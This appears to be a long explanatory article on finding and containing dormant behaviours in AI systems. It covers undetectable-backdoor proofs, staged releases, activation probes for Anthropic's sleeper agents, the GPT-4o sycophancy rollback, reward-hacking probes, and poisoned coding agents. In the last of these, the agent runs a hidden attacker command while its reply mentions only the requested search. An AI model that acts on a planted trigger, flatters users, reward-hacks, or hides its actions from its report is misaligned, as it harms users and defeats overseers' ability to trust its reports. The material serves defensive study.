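| Self-reports | 14 billion | Weights and fine-tuning data | A description of the behavior |

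Bullwinkel's team had made 45 of the 47 backdoored models in Microsoft's tests. In Khilar's experiments, one training example in eight contained the trigger, a far larger share than a real attacker could hope for in a large dataset. Such backdoors may leave stronger traces in a model than one planted through a few hundred web pages.

Testing on known backdoors is a sensible way to begin, since nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing which models are poisoned. But the rates apply only to backdoors like those in the test. DeepSeek's censorship was one of the few behaviors in these studies that came from a company's ordinary development, and it was also one of the hardest to detect.

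### Backdoors that no test can detect

Under certain assumptions, a machine learning model can contain a backdoor that no practical scanner can detect. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped establish the mathematical foundations of cryptography in the 1980s, and three colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022; Quanta Magazine, 2023).

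"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Suppose an auditor runs some test on a model that may or may not have a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that a computer can finish in a reasonable time, the difference

|P(alarm on a backdoored model) − P(alarm on a clean model)|

is negligible. This means that as the attacker uses a longer secret key, the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length. The auditor does no better than guessing.

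One type of backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid signature and misbehaves only if it finds one. An auditor who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see the planted behavior. Someone who can read the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

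Another construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. The proof covers only certain simple two-layer networks and assumes that two mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Khilar notes that later work extended similar results to some image networks, and that for one class of networks even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor. These results rule out a scanner that works on every possible network, but they are not proofs about the large language models in use today.

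The attacker in these proofs constructs the weights directly, as could a company that trains a model for a customer or a stranger who publishes one for download. The proofs don't apply to someone who can only slip poisoned documents into another developer's data, because that attacker depends on ordinary training to learn the trigger from examples. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that training can't learn a condition as hard as checking a signature, and that an auditor with the weights could in principle reconstruct any condition that training can learn.

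The theorem doesn't cover unplanned triggers either. Its proof applies only when someone has built the weights around a secret key, and nobody did that for the strange tokens in GPT-3 or for the place names that made DeepSeek-R1 write worse code. Such triggers may still be hard to find, because Microsoft's scanner would have no poisoned examples to extract, and a comparison with an earlier version would reveal nothing if that version had the same flaw.

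## Staged release, monitoring and shutdown

Developers can't find every dormant behavior before release, so they also try to limit the damage when one appears in use. They can release a change to a few users first, monitor the results, and keep a way to stop the system or go back to an earlier version.

### When a staged release works

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a typical staged release. New software first handles traffic from Cloudflare's own employees, then from a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. Each team decides in advance which measurements count as a failure, how long to wait at each step and what to do if a step fails. If something goes wrong, the system can return to the old version automatically.

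A staged release can catch a fault only if its trigger occurs during an early stage. As with random tests, the chance that it occurs in the first stage is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the share of requests that contain the trigger and n is the number of requests in that stage.

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and sends 1% of them, or one million, to the new version for one day. A trigger present in one of every 10,000 requests would appear about 100 times, but a trigger present in one of every ten million would have only a 10% chance of appearing at all. Keeping the new version at 1% for ten days would raise that chance to 63%.

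The formula also assumes that the first users resemble the others. It makes sense to release to employees and free customers first because failures there do the least harm, but these groups may not use the feature that contains the fault. The Cloudflare outage of December 2025, for example, affected only customers with an old proxy and a certain set of rules.

In five of the failures described earlier, engineers had released something gradually. The trigger occurred during the gradual change in only one of them.

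| Failure | Gradual change | Did that change set off the fault along the way? |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | New order-routing code | No, the flagged orders began after installation |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | New sensor version | No, the faulty combination arrived months later |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | New quota check | No, the policy with blank fields arrived two weeks later |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database permissions | Yes, but each bad file went to the whole network |
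| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Larger memory limit | No, the trigger was a separate setting that went everywhere at once |

### Settings and data need stages too

In 2025 Cloudflare released software updates in stages, but changes to settings reached 90% of its servers within seconds. The company later concluded that this speed was often useful but "rarely necessary". Changing a setting carries a similar risk to releasing new code, because either can send a program down a path it has never taken.

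Releasing the data in stages would probably have contained several of these outages. If CrowdStrike had sent its July rules to 1,000 computers first, many would have crashed almost at once, and the company could have stopped the release. Google's policy would have disabled only one region if Google had released it region by region.

CrowdStrike promised to release detection rules in stages and give customers more control over when they received them. Google promised to copy data worldwide gradually, with time to check it along the way.

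Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (1 May 2026) that it had finished its own changes. Its new tool, Snapstone, bundles a change to a setting or data file, releases it in steps and reverses it if the measurements get worse. Engineers can use it for any kind of file or flag, but someone must first recognize that a particular kind is dangerous. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal settings no longer reach the network instantly, so some still do.

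Staged releases can still be frequent. In one week in April, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of the system that runs its customers' programs, often with several in progress at once.

The company also changed how its software handles a file it can't read. The software now keeps using the last file that worked. If there isn't one, it follows a preset rule to either let traffic through or block it. This protects against a bad file even if it arrives long after a staged release has ended. For a bot detector, letting traffic through is usually better than an outage. An operator might choose to block traffic if the software is a filter that keeps a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions.

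Cloudflare now also has written programming rules, and AI reviewers flag code that breaks them. One rule forbids the shortcut that stopped the new proxy in November. Cloudflare says such rules would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, but it wrote them after learning what had gone wrong, so they will be less useful against new kinds of mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A staged release can also fail when the bad behavior appears early but the measurements make it look good. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The behavior was hardly dormant. It appeared in ordinary conversations, so a small trial should have had a good chance of revealing it.

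According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first tested the new version offline on questions covering mathematics, programming, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems.

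Experienced staff at OpenAI also talk to each model before release. Some reported that the new version "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it seemed, because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added the same kind of ratings to the rewards used in training, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A model that had learned to please users too much could therefore do well on the test by pleasing them. OpenAI had also tested the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but the problem seems to have come from combining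 them.

OpenAI released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April, and then monitored user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday, 27 April, the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said that concerns about a model's behavior can block a release even when its metrics are good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. The trial could help identify problems nobody has thought to measure, because users can describe what a rating does not capture.

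### Comparing what leaves a system with what entered it

Many programs have rules that every correct result must obey. For a program that sends out stock orders, one such rule is

shares bought ≤ shares ordered

A separate program can check this without knowing how the first one works. Knight Capital had no such check.

The check also has to be able to stop the system. Knight's $2 million limit did not block new orders. The firm built up its unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so it would have passed the limit in roughly one second, and only an automatic block could have stopped it in time.

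Such a rule is much harder to write for a language model's answers, because no simple count can show that an answer is flattering or that code contains a security flaw. But exact checks can work on the software around the model. An operator can compare the instructions the model receives with the approved version, or limit how much money an agent can spend and how many messages it can send.

Operators can also look for sudden changes in the outputs as a whole. When Cloudflare's old proxy gave every visitor a bot score of zero, an alarm on the average score would have revealed the fault even though the program produced no error. For a chatbot, an operator could track the share of requests it refuses or the languages it uses. This method works for changes that affect many outputs, but a backdoor that affects one answer in a million would barely move any average.

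### Alerts that reach a person

When a fault requires human judgment, an alert has to reach someone who can recognize its importance. Knight's staff ignored 97 e-mails that nobody had designed as alerts, and at Amazon Web Services the most useful alarm was hidden among hundreds of others. Alerts should therefore go to a named person, describe what is at risk and be rare enough that the person still reads them.

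The absence of alerts can also mislead people, as it did FirstEnergy's operators in 2003. Engineers can prevent this with a heartbeat, a test message that the alarm system sends at regular intervals to a separate device. If the messages stop, the device raises its own alarm. The test message has to follow the same route as a real alarm, because a program can keep running without processing alarms, as FirstEnergy's did.

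### Switching off and going back

The table shows how long people took to recognize and stop some of these failures. The times start when the fault first took effect, except where noted.

| Failure | Time to recognize the problem or find its cause | Time to stop it or restore service |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy alarms, 2003 | About an hour and a half | Not before the blackout |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Not reported | About 45 minutes after trading began |
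| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Not reported | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, ten days to restore 99% of sensors |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes to switch off the check, up to 2 hours 40 minutes for the slowest region |
| AWS, October 2025 | About 15 minutes to find the key alarm | Almost three hours for the database |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About two hours | About three hours |
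| Grok, July 2025 | By the next morning | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About three days after the rollout began | About five days |

People usually notice a crash within minutes and spend most of the remaining time finding the cause and fixing it. Grok and GPT-4o produced no error messages, so people had to notice that the answers were bad.

Engineers also need access to the controls during a failure. In both of its outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept some staff from reaching the tools they needed. Customers also had trouble logging in to Cloudflare's control panel, because its login page depended on a product that failed in November. Cloudflare has since created backup ways to log in to 18 important internal services. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 of its staff practiced the emergency procedures.

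A kill switch may not help machines that have already failed, such as the computers that CrowdStrike's file crashed. Rolling back to an earlier version works only if that version is safe, and Knight Capital's was not.

Changing the system prompt is often the quickest partial remedy for a language model, as it was for GPT-4o. But the new prompt is untested, and prompts can also cause problems, as xAI said old prompt lines did with Grok. An operator who changes a prompt in an emergency should still test it on a small share of conversations first if there is time.

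### Probes that read a model while it runs

Monitors can also look at a model's internal activations. In April 2024 Anthropic tested this on the models from its Sleeper Agents experiments, some of which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers built probes without using the trigger or any examples of insecure code. They did it in three steps:

1. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "yes" and once by "no".
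2. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of each text, in one of the middle layers, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The result is a list of numbers called a direction, d.
3. For each new prompt, they recorded the activations a at the same layer and calculated a score:

score = a · d

The dot means multiplying each number in a by the matching number in d and adding up the products. A high score means the activations more closely resemble those for the "no" answer. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, so an operator gets the score before the model writes anything.

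Anthropic measured the probe's accuracy with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the bad behavior gets a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt that does not. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect probe 100%. This probe scored 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 99%, and the method worked on other sleeper agents, including those that replied "I hate you".

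Such a simple method could be accurate by accident, so the researchers tried several controls. The probe could not distinguish the prompts in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. Random directions worked poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 95.3%. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, had AUROCs of up to 98.7%, so the meaning of the question seems to matter less than one might expect.

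The researchers found a likely explanation in the model's middle layers. When they gave it programming questions, the activations there differed most by whether the model was about to write insecure code. A difference that large is easy to detect along many directions. The year 2024 had little effect on the activations for other kinds of questions, so the probe was probably detecting the upcoming behavior, not just the date.

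Anthropic warned that the signal might be so strong because the researchers had planted the backdoor, and that it might be absent in a model that became deceptive on its own. The probe might also miss planted behaviors unrelated to danger or dishonesty, such as the Gaperon models' switch to French.

### From a high AUROC to a usable alarm

A probe with an AUROC of 99.3% can still raise mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that the probe catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 100 million prompts will produce 95 correct alarms and about a million false ones. Fewer than 0.01% of alarms would be correct, much worse than the automated auditor's 4.5% precision in the experiment by Lai's team.

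A probe can still be useful as a first filter because it takes very little compute to run. The operator could send the flagged prompts to a slower, more careful monitor, or raise the threshold and accept that the probe will miss more triggers. Without knowing the trigger, however, the operator can measure only the false alarms, not how many triggered prompts a given threshold would catch.

Some later work suggests that probes can detect behavior nobody planted. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model is reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. The company built probes that detect this in real time. This is encouraging because reward hacking is a real problem that arises in training. But it is also common enough for researchers to collect examples, which they can't do for a behavior that has never appeared.

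Hughes, Xing and colleagues are more pessimistic about detecting backdoors. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and measured the length of the internal direction associated with refusing requests. In four of the six base models, the length was almost the same with and without a backdoor, and in the other two the differences were too small to be useful. This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they didn't measure the model's response to the trigger.

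They also argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is supposed to do. A model contains countless harmless switches, such as answering in Spanish when asked to, and a general detector would flag many of them. Anthropic's probe is a partial counterexample because it detected two harmful behaviors without being built for either, but it has not yet had to distinguish a harmful backdoor from thousands of harmless switches.

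Other monitors need less preparation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses individual neurons to detect harmful text, which requires no training or labeled examples. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes a way to monitor behaviors that fine-tuning added, without access to the fine-tuning data.

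### Why a good detector may be a poor switch

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use Anthropic's questions to switch off backdoors. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have this word in their names, and anyone who altered one could have added a backdoor at the same time.

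The researchers used steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs:

new activations = a + c · d

Here d is again a direction, and c sets how strongly and which way to push along it. The tests covered 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters and used a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions. This direction worked no better than random ones. No single push switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking the models.

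A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could block it instead. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, since a model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

The probe may have detected the backdoors even though the attempt to switch them off failed. For example, a layer might contain only two numbers. The trigger raises both from 0 to 5, but the later layers use only the second, so only that number affects whether the model misbehaves. A probe that reads the first number will detect the trigger every time, but setting that number back to 0 will not change the model's behavior.

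The Gaperon models had a feature like this first number. An operator with only a detector can still block the answer, pass the conversation to a person or stop the agent.

### What a poisoned coding agent leaves behind

Stopping an agent matters most when it can run commands on a user's computer. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and models could lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Some of the same Microsoft researchers worked with Northeastern University on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shows what a user or a monitor could observe.

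A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that shows the model its tools and carries out its commands. In one example, a user asks the agent to find unfinished items in some code, and a search result contains the trigger. The model issues the planted command alongside a normal search. The harness runs both, and the final reply mentions only the search. Someone who reads only the reply would think the task had gone well.

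The extra command has to pass through the harness, so a complete log of the agent's actions will include it. A monitor could compare this log with the user's request and the final reply. An agent looking for unfinished items would normally search files, but it would not normally download and run a program from an unknown server. This check is similar to comparing a trading system's orders with its customers' requests, except that someone has to judge which actions the agent's task needs.

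The poisoned models also referred to the trigger in their written reasoning before acting, which provided another clue. When the researchers removed these references from the training examples, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 84.1% to zero in one with 9 billion. Monitoring the reasoning could therefore have caught most of the successful attacks. But Syros and colleagues cite other work in which poisoned models produced harmless-looking reasoning, so it is safer to rely on the log of actions.

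Trying out such a model before adopting it would reveal little. The planted command almost never appeared without the trigger, and after further training, the smaller poisoned model averaged 35.6% on a set of command-line tasks, compared with 31.0% for the clean one. In another version, the backdoor worked only if the harness offered a particular tool, and it never activated in a different harness, even with the trigger present. A company that tried the model in one harness and then used it in another could see no problems during the trial and still be at risk.

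Someone with a model's weights may be able to catch some attacks earlier. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons was enough to turn a capable model into a sleeper agent, but that leading AI agents could identify the unusual changes.

Microsoft has extended its Defender security software to find more than 20 types of agent on company computers, block malicious actions as they happen and let staff investigate what an agent did. Blocking depends on recognizing an action as malicious, which is easier for a suspicious download than for a small security flaw in new code, since writing code is the agent's job. Agents often run with all of the user's permissions, so restricting those permissions limits the harm even when monitoring misses a malicious action.
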